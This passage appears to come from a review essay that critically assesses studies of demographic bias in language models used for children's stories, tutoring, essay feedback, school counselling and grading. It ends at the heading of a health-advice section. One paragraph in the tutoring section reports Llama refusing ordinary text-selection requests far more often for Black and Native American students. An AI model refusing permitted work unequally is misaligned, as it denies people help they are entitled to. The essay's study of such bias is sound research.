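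Both this study and the one on occupations tested GPT-4o. Most of the human workers it wrote about were women, but hardly any of the animals were female. This fits the earlier finding by Lum and colleagues that a model's bias on one realistic task does not reliably predict its bias on another. A developer who tested only stories about doctors and plumbers might conclude that the model wrote too few male characters.

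Finkley and colleagues argue that developers train models to use neutral language as a safeguard against bias, and that this has nearly erased female characters. They call this a hypothesis, since they can't see how companies train most of these models. The erasure is clear, but their figures only weakly support the claim that neutral language caused it. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, yet it had the second-highest share of female characters, and the balance among its gendered characters was close to that of people. The two least neutral models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, mostly replaced neutral animals with male ones. If a model with GPT-5.1's tendencies never used neutral language, nearly all of its animals would be male.

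People completed only the story set at the river, while the models' overall figures cover all four settings, so the fairer comparison is with the models' river stories. In those, the models made 31.6% of the animals male and 2.8% female, which is fewer male characters than people wrote and about a fifth as many female ones. Readers of *The Pudding* may not be typical writers, and a three-sentence story gives fewer chances to use a pronoun than a full bedtime story, but none of these differences would explain why female bears are so rare.

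### Stories for a particular child

A parent who asks for a story "for my daughter" tells the model the child's gender but not what she likes. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond to such demographic cues. They asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, changing only the child's gender, the narrator (such as a father or aunt) and the family's country of origin. They counted words from psychologists' lists in 62,711 stories.

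Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about acting and achieving (agency) and 6.7% fewer about warmth and relationships (communion). They had 18.9% more words for assertiveness and 14.4% fewer for sociability. The overall differences in agency and communion were in the same direction for all 35 countries and all 12 narrators.

The pattern is consistent but small within any one story. Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per thousand, or about one extra word in every two 200-word stories. The difference would add up for a child who heard a story every night, though the study did not test any effect on children. The ratio of agency to communion words was 16% higher for sons overall, but models varied widely. It was about 49% higher in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely different in Mistral 7B.

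Word counts are an uncertain measure of plot. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgements of warmth agreed fairly well with the communion counts (a correlation of 0.67), but their judgements of agency correlated only weakly with the agency counts (0.25), and that correlation could be due to chance. The counts also cover every character, and a story for a son need not have a boy as its hero. The study is therefore good evidence of a difference in vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that boys get more adventurous heroes.

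*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) examined the main characters in 5,531 stories from three models. Descriptions of appearance were 55% more common when the child was a girl than when the child was a boy. Across the full text, "flower" and "garden" were typical of stories for daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" of stories for sons.

The stories reflected ethnicity much more strongly than gender. From the text alone, a classifier identified the parent's stated ethnicity 85% of the time, compared with 17% for always guessing the most common group. It identified the child's gender (daughter, son or simply "child") 58% of the time, compared with 33%. Part of this is trivial, because 91 of 100 sampled stories mentioned the family's details in the opening lines. But stories for non-Western children also focused far more on heritage, tradition and family, and those for Middle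 Eastern families were very often set in deserts. A parent who mentions a Persian background may well want some of this, but a child in Tehran might also like a story about a city or a spaceship.

These patterns change with the language of the story. For *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages with three small open-weight models. The two larger models (8 billion parameters each) used more words of warmth and community for girls in every language. Other differences were less stable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gender differences in English bore little or no resemblance to those in several other languages, so an English audit could mislead a company that sells the same story app in Arabic or Swahili.

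The stories also differed by social class. In Qwen 3 8B's output, "market" and "diligent" were typical of working-class children's stories, while "creative" and "garden" were typical of wealthy children's stories. Stories from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender differences, apparently because they were too generic.

Generic plots can be a problem in their own right. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The stories included national symbols, but most had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event.

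## Tutors: the difficulty of explanations and the help given

A tutor has to judge how difficult an explanation should be. A pupil learns little from one that is too easy and gets lost in one that is too hard. Human tutors find the level by watching the pupil work. A language model that has a pupil's profile but no examples of their work yet may infer the level from the profile.

### Explanations for a described student

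Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested these guesses with 27 labels for race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. They told a model that it was teaching a subject to, say, a low-income student, and gave it one of two tasks. In the ranking task, the model picked the best of three or five ready-made texts at different levels. These texts were news articles for learners of English, explanations from videos in which an expert explains a topic to people ranging from a child to another expert, explanations written by GPT-4o, and competition maths problems with solutions. In the generation task, the model wrote its own explanation.

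Both prompts called for an explanation suited to the student's experience and prior knowledge, and the label was the only clue to either. A model could hardly follow the instruction without inferring knowledge from the label. The test is therefore more useful for detecting a model's assumptions about a group than for predicting how often a real tutor would act on them.

To score the written explanations, the team averaged three readability formulas, which estimate the American school grade a reader needs. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

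grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

The other two formulas also combine sentence length with a measure of long words. An explanation with 100 words, 5 sentences and 140 syllables gets a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8.7. When the prompt stated a level, the average score did rise with it, from about 7 for a child to 10 for a teenager, 13 for a college student and 20 for an expert.

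The three models in every experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all wrote explanations that matched stereotypes about disability, income and national origin. Low-income students, for example, got simpler explanations than high-income ones. For sex, the results from Gemini and Llama went against the stereotype that boys are cleverer, and GPT-4o's were mixed.

The explanations also differed in content. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student as swapping apples for oranges, and assumed that a high-income student might have a background in international business. It told a Christian student that plumbing was a way to look after God's gifts. All the models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English and they answered every other student in English.

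In the ranking task, the pattern was often reversed, with Gemini and Llama tending to pick harder texts for groups stereotyped as less able. GPT-4o did the same for disabled students but picked easier news articles for female students than for male ones. Weissburg and colleagues count any difference between groups, in either direction, as bias because material that is too hard can also hold a student back.

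Llama refused to pick a text more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students and less than 20% of the time for everyone else. The scores exclude these refusals, but in a real tutor they would matter more than a text at slightly the wrong level.

The ranking task also has a weakness, because many of the models picked easier texts than expected for students the prompt described as experts. If a model can't reliably match texts to experts, its choices for other groups may not show how it rates their ability.

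### Two scores for bias

Weissburg and colleagues sum up their results in two scores, which later researchers have adopted. Let F(s) be the average level that a model picked or wrote for group s. The team first compares each group with the others in its category, such as the income groups:

Z(s) = [F(s) − mean of F] / standard deviation of F.

The scores are then

mean absolute bias = average of |Z(s)|

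maximum difference bias = largest Z(s) − smallest Z(s).

Income had the highest mean absolute bias, and income and disability had the highest maximum difference bias. Sex and race were lowest on both.

As printed in the paper, these formulas do not show the size of the gap between groups. Suppose a model writes at grades 10, 11 and 12 for low-, middle- and high-income students. The standard deviation is 0.82, so the Z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the mean absolute bias is 0.82 and the maximum difference bias is 2.45. If the grades were 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, neither score would change. A category with two groups would always have a mean absolute bias of 1 and a maximum difference bias of 2, however close the groups were.

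The scores therefore can't show that models treat income groups more unequally than racial groups. The significance tests are more useful. Nearly all gave p-values below 0.001, which is good evidence that the differences were consistent across subjects, but p-values don't measure how large the differences were.

### Indian and American profiles

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tasks with fuller profiles and reported gaps in grade levels. Each Indian profile combined caste category, income, gender, disability, type of college, school board, location and language of instruction. American profiles had race instead of caste, and type of school instead of school board and language. The team sampled 100 profiles for each country and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, all now old models. The problems came from the same competition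 maths collection and from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges.

The table shows some of the gaps in reading level. The first three rows are for GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the entrance-exam problems. IITs are India's most selective engineering colleges.

| Groups compared | Average grades | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low income, India | 11.11 and 10.68 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
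| High and low income, United States | 11.23 and 10.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Non-disabled and disabled, United States | 11.33 and 10.57 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| High income at an IIT and low income at a state college, India | 11.26 and 10.11 | 1.15 | 0.47 |

The last column is Cohen's d, an effect size that divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. A d of 0.21 is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random explanation for a high-income student would be harder than a random one from the comparison group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

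Income had a significant effect in all four models and both countries, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.21 to 0.81. With a d of 0.21, a random result from the income group with the higher average would exceed one from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with about 72% for a d of 0.81. The 0.81 comes from a version of the ranking task in which Qwen played the student instead of the teacher. The largest income effect on a written explanation was 0.42, for GPT-4o.

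The models also gave simpler explanations to Indian students schooled in Hindi or a regional language, even though every prompt was in English. The effect size (d) was between 0.14 and 0.26 in three models, and GPT-4o's was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless call language the strongest influence in India, partly because the most complex tenth of maths explanations all went to students from English-language schools. This is hard to reconcile with the effect sizes, because with a d of 0.26 and groups of equal size, those students should make up only about 61% of the top tenth. The 100% figure may come from ranking the averages of a few combined groups instead of individual explanations.

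A tutor would have more reason to adjust to a student's language than to their income, since a student who went to a Hindi-language school may find short English sentences easier. But the profile gave only the language of schooling, and many students from Hindi-language schools read English well.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave disabled students simpler explanations in nearly all conditions. The profile did not specify the disability, and a student who uses a wheelchair does not need simpler physics explanations for that reason. GPT-OSS 20B instead gave disabled Indian students slightly more complex explanations (d = 0.15).

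Caste, race, gender, school board and type of school mostly had no significant effect. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference between the general category and the Scheduled Castes, the official name for groups once treated as untouchable, rounded to 0.00. Among the exceptions, GPT-4o gave simpler maths explanations for one of the Hispanic labels than for white students. Gupta and colleagues suggest that caste may have an indirect effect, through the type of college or the language of schooling. It often does in real life, but the team varied caste separately from the other details in these profiles, so an indirect effect could not explain much here.

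### The 2.55-grade gap

The paper's main result is a gap of 2.55 grades between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles. According to Gupta and colleagues, combined disadvantages produce a larger gap than the sum of their separate effects.

However, much of the gap could simply be the sum of separate gaps. For GPT-4o-mini's Indian profiles, the gaps for income, disability, college, location and language add up to roughly two grades. The clearest sign of compounding is in the last row of the table, where the combined gap for income and college is 1.15, compared with about 0.8 if their separate gaps are added. But the 100 profiles are spread over twelve combinations of income and college, leaving only about eight in each, and those may also differ in disability or language. Comparing the two ends of a long list also tends to exaggerate a gap, because extreme results are partly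 due to chance.

The gap among students at IITs is smaller but more convincing. Those with low or middle incomes and a disadvantaged caste got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their high-income, high-caste classmates did. All of them would have passed the very competitive exam that the explained problems came from. Their profiles therefore contained good evidence of ability, but the model still wrote differently according to social background.

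### Whether simpler explanations are worse

A readability formula measures the length of words and sentences, so a text with difficult mathematics can still score as easy to read. Splitting each of the five sentences in the 100-word explanation in two, without changing a word, would lower its score from 8.7 to 4.8. That drop is larger than the gap between the most and least privileged profiles.

In an example from Gupta and colleagues, Qwen explained to two students how to find the phase angle in a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor. The explanation for a high-income student at an IIT scored 18.66, and the one for a disabled, low-income, rural student at a state college scored 8.42. The first opens with a 37-word sentence about the student's good education, which raises the reading level but contains no physics. The second starts by defining a lamp, a capacitor and a phase angle.

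The physics is much the same in both explanations. Both give the correct current but wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The two voltages peak at different times, so the correct figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts.

The two students got unequal help, though. The researchers had limited the length of each answer, and the simpler explanation used so much of its space on definitions that it ended before reaching the solution. The other explanation reached the correct angle, 60°, despite its mistake. A product with a higher limit might have finished both, but even without a limit, a tutor does some harm by spending a student's time on definitions the student already knows.

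Simpler text may also teach better. Many students would learn more from the second explanation's definitions than from the first one's compliments. Neither study measured learning, and Gupta and colleagues say they make no claim about which level is best for teaching. Yet their conclusion that simpler explanations disadvantage students depends on such a claim, which would need trials with real students to support it.

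The best reply to this objection is that models also chose easier material in the ranking task. The maths problems have five levels of difficulty, and harder problems need more mathematics regardless of sentence length. When a model picks lower-level problems for low-income students, it is underestimating them, and the readability formula cannot explain the result. In a tutoring product, this choice would determine which problems students practise.

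The reply holds for income in the models Gupta and colleagues tested. It holds less well in general, because Weissburg and colleagues found that models often picked harder material for disadvantaged groups. On the same kind of maths problems, GPT-4o chose higher levels for disabled students. Together, the two studies are good evidence that models treat income as a sign of ability and that a label alone can change the level of an explanation, but weak evidence that disadvantaged pupils would learn less as a result.

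Both tests also resemble a pupil's first minute with a tutor. After a few answers, the tutor has better evidence about the pupil than a demographic label. Weissburg and colleagues point out that a model may then correct its first guess, although nobody has shown how quickly this happens. If a wrong guess leads the tutor to set easy problems, the pupil has little chance to show that they can solve harder ones.

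### Help over a whole conversation

Measuring reading level leaves out much of what a tutor does. A good tutor notices mistakes and gives hints without giving away the answer. Zhao and colleagues built EduFair-Bench to test whether models give this kind of help equally. It has 907 maths questions and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry, at grade 8 and 9 level.

For each question, a tutor model talks with a simulated student for up to ten turns. The student is always Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to act as a struggling, unmotivated pupil who often asks for the answer. The team then repeats the conversation with one detail about the student changed in the tutor's prompt: gender, first language (English or another), immigration background, or family income. The student's prompt stays the same, so a consistent difference between conversations must start with the tutor.

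A model judge scores each of the tutor's turns on five measures:

- whether the tutor recognises the student's mistake
- whether it gives away the answer
- whether it guides the student step by step
- whether it leaves the student a concrete task
- whether it corrects mistakes gently

The other four measures are counts, such as the number of turns and the share that contain a question. On a sample of 180 turns, the judge's agreement with three human annotators ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

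The largest gaps were in physics. The table shows the rank-biserial effect size for each tutor, averaged over the five judged measures, ignoring direction. TutorRL is a version of Qwen2.5 trained for teaching.

| Tutor | First language | Immigration | Family income | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| TutorRL 7B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
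| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Without ties, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.04 with 500 pairs of conversations, and about 0.08 with the 150 physics questions that GPT-5-mini answered. Ties raise both figures. Many of the values in the table, including all of Llama's, could be mostly noise.

The gap for first language in DeepSeek-R1 is much harder to attribute to chance. Much of it comes from the measure for recognising mistakes, which had an effect size of 0.63. That measure applies only after the student has made a mistake, so it may depend on few pairs. But the three measures that apply to every turn averaged 0.20, and chance would produce that only if about 20 of the roughly 500 pairs differed.

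The paper's confidence intervals don't help settle the matter, because their width appears to depend only on the size of the gap. An effect of 0.110 has practically the same interval, from −0.03 to 0.25, for GPT-5-mini on 272 maths questions and for DeepSeek-R1 on 907. A correctly calculated interval should be narrower for the larger sample.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender and income. Across all five tutors and three subjects, the average gap is 0.12 for first language, 0.10 for both immigration and family income, and 0.08 for gender. Language does have the largest gap, but immigration stands out mainly because of DeepSeek-R1.

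It is also unclear which group got the better tutoring. Zhao and colleagues do not say in their discussion, where they describe the size of the gaps, and the measures did not all favour the same group. DeepSeek-R1 recognised one language group's physics mistakes more often but gave the other group more step-by-step guidance. A tutor might reasonably give more guidance to a student who is still learning English, but has no good reason to miss more of any student's mistakes.

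### Names and mistaken identities

In a second version of the test, the tutor got only the student's name (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon). The average effect size was about 0.07 in maths and chemistry and 0.14 in physics. Chance alone would give about 0.07 if about 170 pairs differed, so there is little sign of an effect in maths and chemistry. The evidence is stronger in physics, although part of the gap may come from the particular names.

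Names also affected the tutors differently than stated labels did. Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to labels, but its average in physics rose to 0.205 when the two names differed in both gender and ethnicity. GPT-5-mini generally responded less to names than to labels.

A tutor can also be wrong about a student's gender. To test the effect, the team told the simulated student its gender and told the tutor either the same gender or the opposite one. In 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gap between the genders was larger when the tutor had been misinformed, and the four exceptions were small. For Qwen2.5 in maths, the gap rose from 0.073 to 0.238.

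Zhao and colleagues interpret this as contradictory information making the gap worse, but the explanation may be simpler. Suppose a tutor gives 3 points more guidance to a student it believes is a girl, and a simulated student playing a girl behaves in a way that leads any tutor to give 2 points less. When the tutor and student are given the same gender, the effects partly cancel and girls get 1 point more than boys. When the tutor is given the wrong gender, the effects add up to a gap of 5 points, even if the tutor notices no contradiction. If so, a small gap in the ordinary test can hide two larger effects, one from the tutor and one from the student's behaviour.

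The use of a simulated student limits all of these results. Sparks (2025) reported in *Education Week* on a study in which simulated students did better than real ones in maths and reading and made different kinds of mistakes. Zhao and colleagues told their simulated student to struggle, which should correct for the better performance but not for the different mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, which plays the student, also carries on to the next turn after a blunt correction, when a real pupil might give up.

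### A commercial tutor with different models

A company that sells a tutor adds its own instructions and course material to the model, which could reduce or increase any bias. In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested one such product, LiveHint AI, a maths tutor from the American company Carnegie Learning that gives step-by-step help with problems from the company's courses. They swapped the underlying model and compared how the tutor treated simulated students.

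The company's head of AI engineering describes the work in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). Some of the students' messages stated an identity, as in "I am Spanish". Others were changed from American to Indian English, or had typos and slang added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than other models to switch language, for instance to Spanish when the student mentioned Spain. It was also more likely to add explanations and use simpler words when the message had typos or slang.

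The account includes no rates for these differences or list of the cues that had no effect. It is evidence that the choice of model can change how a finished tutor responds to a student's background, but not of how often that happens or which model is fairest.

The switch to Spanish matches what Weissburg and colleagues saw with Hispanic students, so it can happen in a product as well as in a bare model. It may help a pupil who struggles with English, but it would be a nuisance to one who mentions Spain and has to answer a maths test in English. The company suggests letting students choose the language. Simpler wording after a typo is harder to judge, since a pupil who types "wat do i do next" may be bad at maths or may just be typing on a phone.

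## Feedback on writing and educational advice

When a maths tutor underestimates a pupil, the pupil's next correct answer may reveal the mistake. Essay feedback lacks this check because an essay has no single right answer, and a pupil who isn't asked for better evidence may never look for it. Teachers increasingly use AI writing coaches to comment quickly on hundreds of drafts, as Sparks (2026) reports in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race, Gender*.

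### The same essay with different labels

*Marked Pedagogies*, a study by Tan and colleagues, used 600 eighth-grade essays. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. Acting as an English teacher, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on passages in every essay, once with no description of the student and once with each of twelve one-line descriptions, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

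A log-odds comparison then identified the words typical of each group's feedback. The table lists some that were significant in more than one model.

| Student described as | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | English, vocabulary, family, cultural | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
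| Asian | White | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy, we | specific, explain, claim, data |
| Learning-disabled | No description | great, let's, easier, shorter | argument, analysis, reasoning, vague |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love, explain | structure, clarity, nuanced, strengthen |
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | error, grammar, unclear, should | compelling, potential, nuanced, consider |

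GPT-4o told one student labelled Black, "Your personal story is powerful!" Students labelled white were more often advised to avoid the first person and stick to facts. GPT-3.5 told a girl that community service could benefit "girls like us". In feedback about the discovery of a hill on Mars, it told a student labelled Hispanic that "your perspective and cultural background may shape how you view this discovery".

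Personal experience can strengthen a letter to a principal about community service, but it is of little use in the Mars essay, where students had to argue from an article. Some of this advice would therefore have led students away from the assignment.

### Praise and withheld criticism

Tan and colleagues identify two patterns, which they name after earlier findings about teachers. Positive feedback bias is too much praise, and feedback withholding bias is too little substantive criticism. They report both patterns for students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled.

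The word lists support this better for some groups than for others. Feedback for Black students contained more praise and fewer words about evidence, but the words most typical of feedback for Hispanic students include almost no praise. Feedback for unmotivated students used "specific", "why" and "explain" more often, which suggests that the tone was friendlier but the criticism remained. The team classified single words instead of whole comments, so the lists can't show how many criticisms a student missed.

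Teachers have shown the same patterns. In an experiment described in Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*, Kent Harber's team asked teachers to comment on a deliberately poor essay. Teachers who thought the writer was Black or Latino gave more praise and less criticism than those who thought the writer was white. *The conflicted language of interracial feedback* reports that people also used simpler words, more personal pronouns and more positive emotion when writing to a Black student, especially if they felt uncomfortable giving feedback. Tan told The Hechinger Report that models are picking up human biases, which is plausible because they learn from so much human writing.

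Withholding criticism can harm students because they don't find out what to improve. Too much praise can suggest that a weak draft is finished, and praise in noticeably simple language may also show that the teacher expects little.

Some evidence suggests that well-delivered criticism helps. Yeager et al. (2014), in *Breaking the cycle of mistrust*, studied seventh-graders who received critical comments from their teacher. For some, the feedback stressed the teacher's high standards and belief that the student could meet them. These students were more likely to submit a revision and, in a second study, wrote better final drafts. The effects were generally stronger for Black students. Since all the students received criticism, the experiments don't measure the effect of withholding it, but they suggest that softening criticism is the wrong way to encourage Black students.

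Wording can also convey confidence in a student. "Agentic" feedback gives students a say in how to revise. According to Scientific American's *Useful Feedback, More Than Praise, Helps Students Flourish*, students, particularly Black students, take it as a sign that the teacher believes they can improve. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the word "consider" most distinguished feedback for high achievers from feedback for low achievers. Language learners and students described as learning-disabled or unmotivated also got "consider" less often, and "try" and "remember" more often.

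### How much the feedback changed

As they had for language learners, Tan and colleagues calculated what share of the feedback's content words were among the twenty most typical of each group. The words typical of feedback for Black students made up 1.0% of content words when the student was not described, 1.4% when the student was described as white and 2.9% when the student was described as Black. The share rose from 3.3% to 6.6% for learning disability and from 5.8% to 10.1% for low motivation. Gender had the smallest effect, with 6.1% when the student was not described and 6.7% for girls.

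The team chose words for their sensitivity to labels, so some increase was inevitable. This choice also affects their finding that labels often changed the feedback about ten times as much as the student's real characteristics or the quality of the essay did, because such words will vary more with labels than with anything else.

When the models had no description of the student, their word choice was closer to their feedback for low achievers than for high achievers. Words typical of feedback for low achievers made up 10.6% of this default feedback, compared with 13.0% when the student was described as a low achiever and 6.4% when the student was described as a high achiever. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the default feedback was rather discouraging.

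Names had much weaker and noisier effects than labels. Names associated with Black Americans somewhat increased words typical of the "Black" label. Names associated with people who were not white or not male slightly increased words typical of learning disability and low motivation.

The strongest results therefore apply mainly to tools that receive labels from school records. The prompt may also have encouraged stereotyping, because it included an instruction to write feedback that would "best address the student's needs", and the label was the only information about those needs. A tool with narrower instructions might respond less to the same label.

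### Whether a teacher would do the same

Tan (2026) argues in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* that a teacher adapts feedback case by case, from knowledge of the individual student, while a model applies the same pattern to everyone who shares a label. This responds to the objection that the models may only be doing what a good teacher would, since good teachers also adapt their feedback to the student.

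The reply is strongest for race and gender, because neither indicates what a writer needs to learn. A model that corrects a student's English more often when told the student is Hispanic is using ethnicity as a substitute for language ability, even though the essay shows how well the student writes English. A teacher may have good reasons to draw on a student's culture, but those reasons come from knowing the student.

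Disability and language are different because schools record them partly so that teachers will adapt. Shorter sentences in the feedback could help a student who reads slowly. But GPT-4o advised students described as learning-disabled to shorten the sentences in their own essays, which changes the goal of the assignment. Extra grammar corrections can help a language learner if they leave room for comments on the argument. The label "learning disability" covers many difficulties, so a teacher would want to know which one the student has before changing anything.

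Teachers' feedback isn't a neutral standard. *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026) describes an experiment by Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian in which 963 American teachers commented on identical maths work next to photographs of different students. Teachers who were also told to emphasise high standards and the student's potential mentioned both strengths and weaknesses more often (38.6% of comments, compared with 26.4%), but they also made more negative remarks about mathematical ability (2.7%, compared with 0.5%). Black and white girls received more of these remarks because of the instruction. The percentages are small, but the experiment shows that even a well-meant instruction can affect groups differently.

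### Advice on courses and careers

A school counsellor's advice can affect which courses a student takes and whether they apply to university. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the role of a counsellor with 15 years of experience. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini Flash 3.5 and two versions of DeepSeek 3.2.

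The team wrote 900 short cases about "a student" and then replaced those words with 14 labels for race and gender, social class or immigrant background. The cases covered ten kinds of decision, including course placement, gifted programmes, discipline and college counselling. For each case, the models answered three multiple-choice questions, which the team scored from 1 to 4. They measured bias as

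Δ = average score with the label − average score for "a student".

The largest gaps were between social classes. In graduation planning, the questions covered the student's potential, chance of success and likely future, from a service job to a professional career. When the case described the student only by a label, low-income students scored 0.59 below "a student" and affluent students 0.39 above. This gap of 0.98 is about a third of the distance from the lowest score to the highest. In college counselling, the gap was 0.89.

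Low-income students enter professional careers less often, so these answers could be defended as accurate forecasts. But a counsellor who gives a student less ambitious advice because of such a forecast helps to make it come true. The study mixed requests for predictions with requests for recommendations, so it can't fully separate forecasts from advice.

First-generation students received slightly favourable treatment overall. In cases about a parent conference, models given only this label rated the parents' involvement and the students' prospects 0.42 higher. Adamczyk and colleagues group the label with immigrant background, but in American schools it often means the first in a family to go to college, and a model could interpret it either way. Students from immigrant families scored 0.34 lower in gifted identification.

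Race had mixed effects. In college counselling, Asian girls scored 0.36 higher than "a student" and African American girls scored 0.37 higher, while Hispanic boys scored lower for gifted programmes and extracurricular activities. Across the six kinds of decision that the team could summarise with a single score, 111 of 756 comparisons (15%) were significant after correction, so the label usually made no clear difference.

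### What a fuller record changed

Other versions of each case added either a vague description of the student, such as "hardworking and engaged in class", or figures, such as a grade average of 2.8 out of 4 and 88% attendance. The average absolute value of Δ was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with figures. For labels of social class, it fell from 0.31 with no description to 0.08 with average grades and attendance.

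The result for social class is good evidence that models rely less on stereotypes when they have facts. Very good or very bad grades could hide a gap by pushing every student's score to the same end of the scale, but average grades leave room for scores to move in either direction. Some of the remaining 0.08 is probably chance.

The overall drop from 0.19 to 0.07 is harder to interpret. When a vague description was negative, nearly every group scored higher than "a student", often by about half a point. A rise that all groups share doesn't disadvantage any of them, but it still increases the average size of Δ.

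Giving models figures about a student did not always reduce bias. Models were asked whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or from outside causes. When the description was vaguely positive, they blamed working-class students more than someone described only as "a student" (Δ = −0.23). When the description gave average grades and attendance, they were more sympathetic to working-class students (Δ = +0.29), a slightly larger gap in the opposite direction.

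The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with a significant difference for only one of the 14 labels, "working-class". Grok 4.1 Fast favoured affluent students over poorer ones more than any other model did. DeepSeek's reasoning version still scored labelled students 0.29 higher than "a student" when the case included average grades.

These results come from single-letter answers. A real counselling tool would write paragraphs and could ask for the student's grades before advising. But a student who tells a chatbot only that their family has little money and asks what to do after school gives it about as much information as the least detailed cases contained.

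### Scoring student work

Scores are easier to compare than comments, but a fair test requires a measure of what each student deserved. In 2024 UPchieve, a non-profit whose volunteers tutor students online, used standardised test results as that measure. For *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, it had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus estimate students' maths scores from transcripts of real tutoring sessions, then checked whether the gap between estimated and actual scores differed by race.

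UPchieve found no significant difference, but the test could have detected only a large one. There were 66 suitable sessions and, judging by the reported statistics, only about 45 entered each analysis, split among five groups. The results for Asian students compared least favourably with those for white students, although this could easily be chance. UPchieve also noticed that the models tended to believe students who said they were bad at maths, whether or not it was true. That could penalise students from cultures that value modesty.

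A much larger study did find a gap for Asian Americans. Researchers at the testing organisation ETS compared human and AI scores on more than 13,000 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the model behind ChatGPT marked Asian American students down more than other groups.

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether signs of social class affect how models grade maths answers. Eight models graded two sets of six answers, each with four correct and two wrong. One set mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the Dollar General set 10.2 percentage points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2.1 points lower. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The other five models were too lenient to reveal any bias, as they gave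 both sets full marks despite the wrong answers.

This is weak evidence of class bias in general. Each model graded the same two sets 30 times, so its scores were consistent, but they might not hold for other students' work. Quinceañeras suggest ethnicity as well as class. In the published example, one answer reads $23.03 in the wealthier student's version and $23.0 in the other. If that difference was in the text the models graded, part of the score gap could be a legitimate deduction.

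An earlier test, *genai is racist period* (2024), changed the music mentioned in a seventh-grader's passage from classical to rap. All five models scored the rap version lower on average, by 0.1 to 2.2 points out of 100, but only GPT-4 Turbo's 1.7-point gap was statistically significant. Claude Opus scored the two versions almost equally but wrote simpler feedback on the rap version, at a reading level of grade 8.3 instead of 9.2.

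A student's writing style can matter more than such details, at least in essays. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 answers in standard English and rewrote each with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. They told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to grade only the content and ignore the style. The table shows how many points out of 10 the essays lost on average.

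| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were significant. Rewriting an essay in slang can also make its argument less precise, and the study's human scores were for each question, not each rewritten version. Teachers might therefore also have taken off some points, though probably fewer for non-native phrasing that left the argument intact.

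In maths and programming, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen took off for non-native phrasing in maths. The models gave most maths answers nearly full marks, which leaves little room for a gap. But *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of...* found a similar result when it compared maths answers by students who used dialect with versions converted to standard English. Small changes in the amount of dialect did not affect GPT's scores, while changes to the grading prompt did.

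## Health advice: how urgent the problem is and what care to seek

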